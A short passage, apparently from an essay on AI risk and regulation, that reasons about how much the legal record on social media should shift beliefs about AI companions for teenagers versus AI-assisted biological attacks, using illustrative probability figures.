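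The appropriate figure for relevance also depends on the kind of harm AI might cause. AI companions for teenagers involve similar users, similar features and some of the same lawyers as social media. If the record is 90 per cent likely to be relevant to them, the belief under the seven-year standard falls to 37 per cent. For a biological attack planned with AI, a relevance of 10 per cent might be more reasonable, and the belief falls only to 49 per cent. That smaller drop is no reason for confidence about biological attacks, because it reflects the record's low relevance to them. An estimate of that risk has to rest mainly on other evidence, such as how well governments have controlled dangerous pathogens and laboratories.
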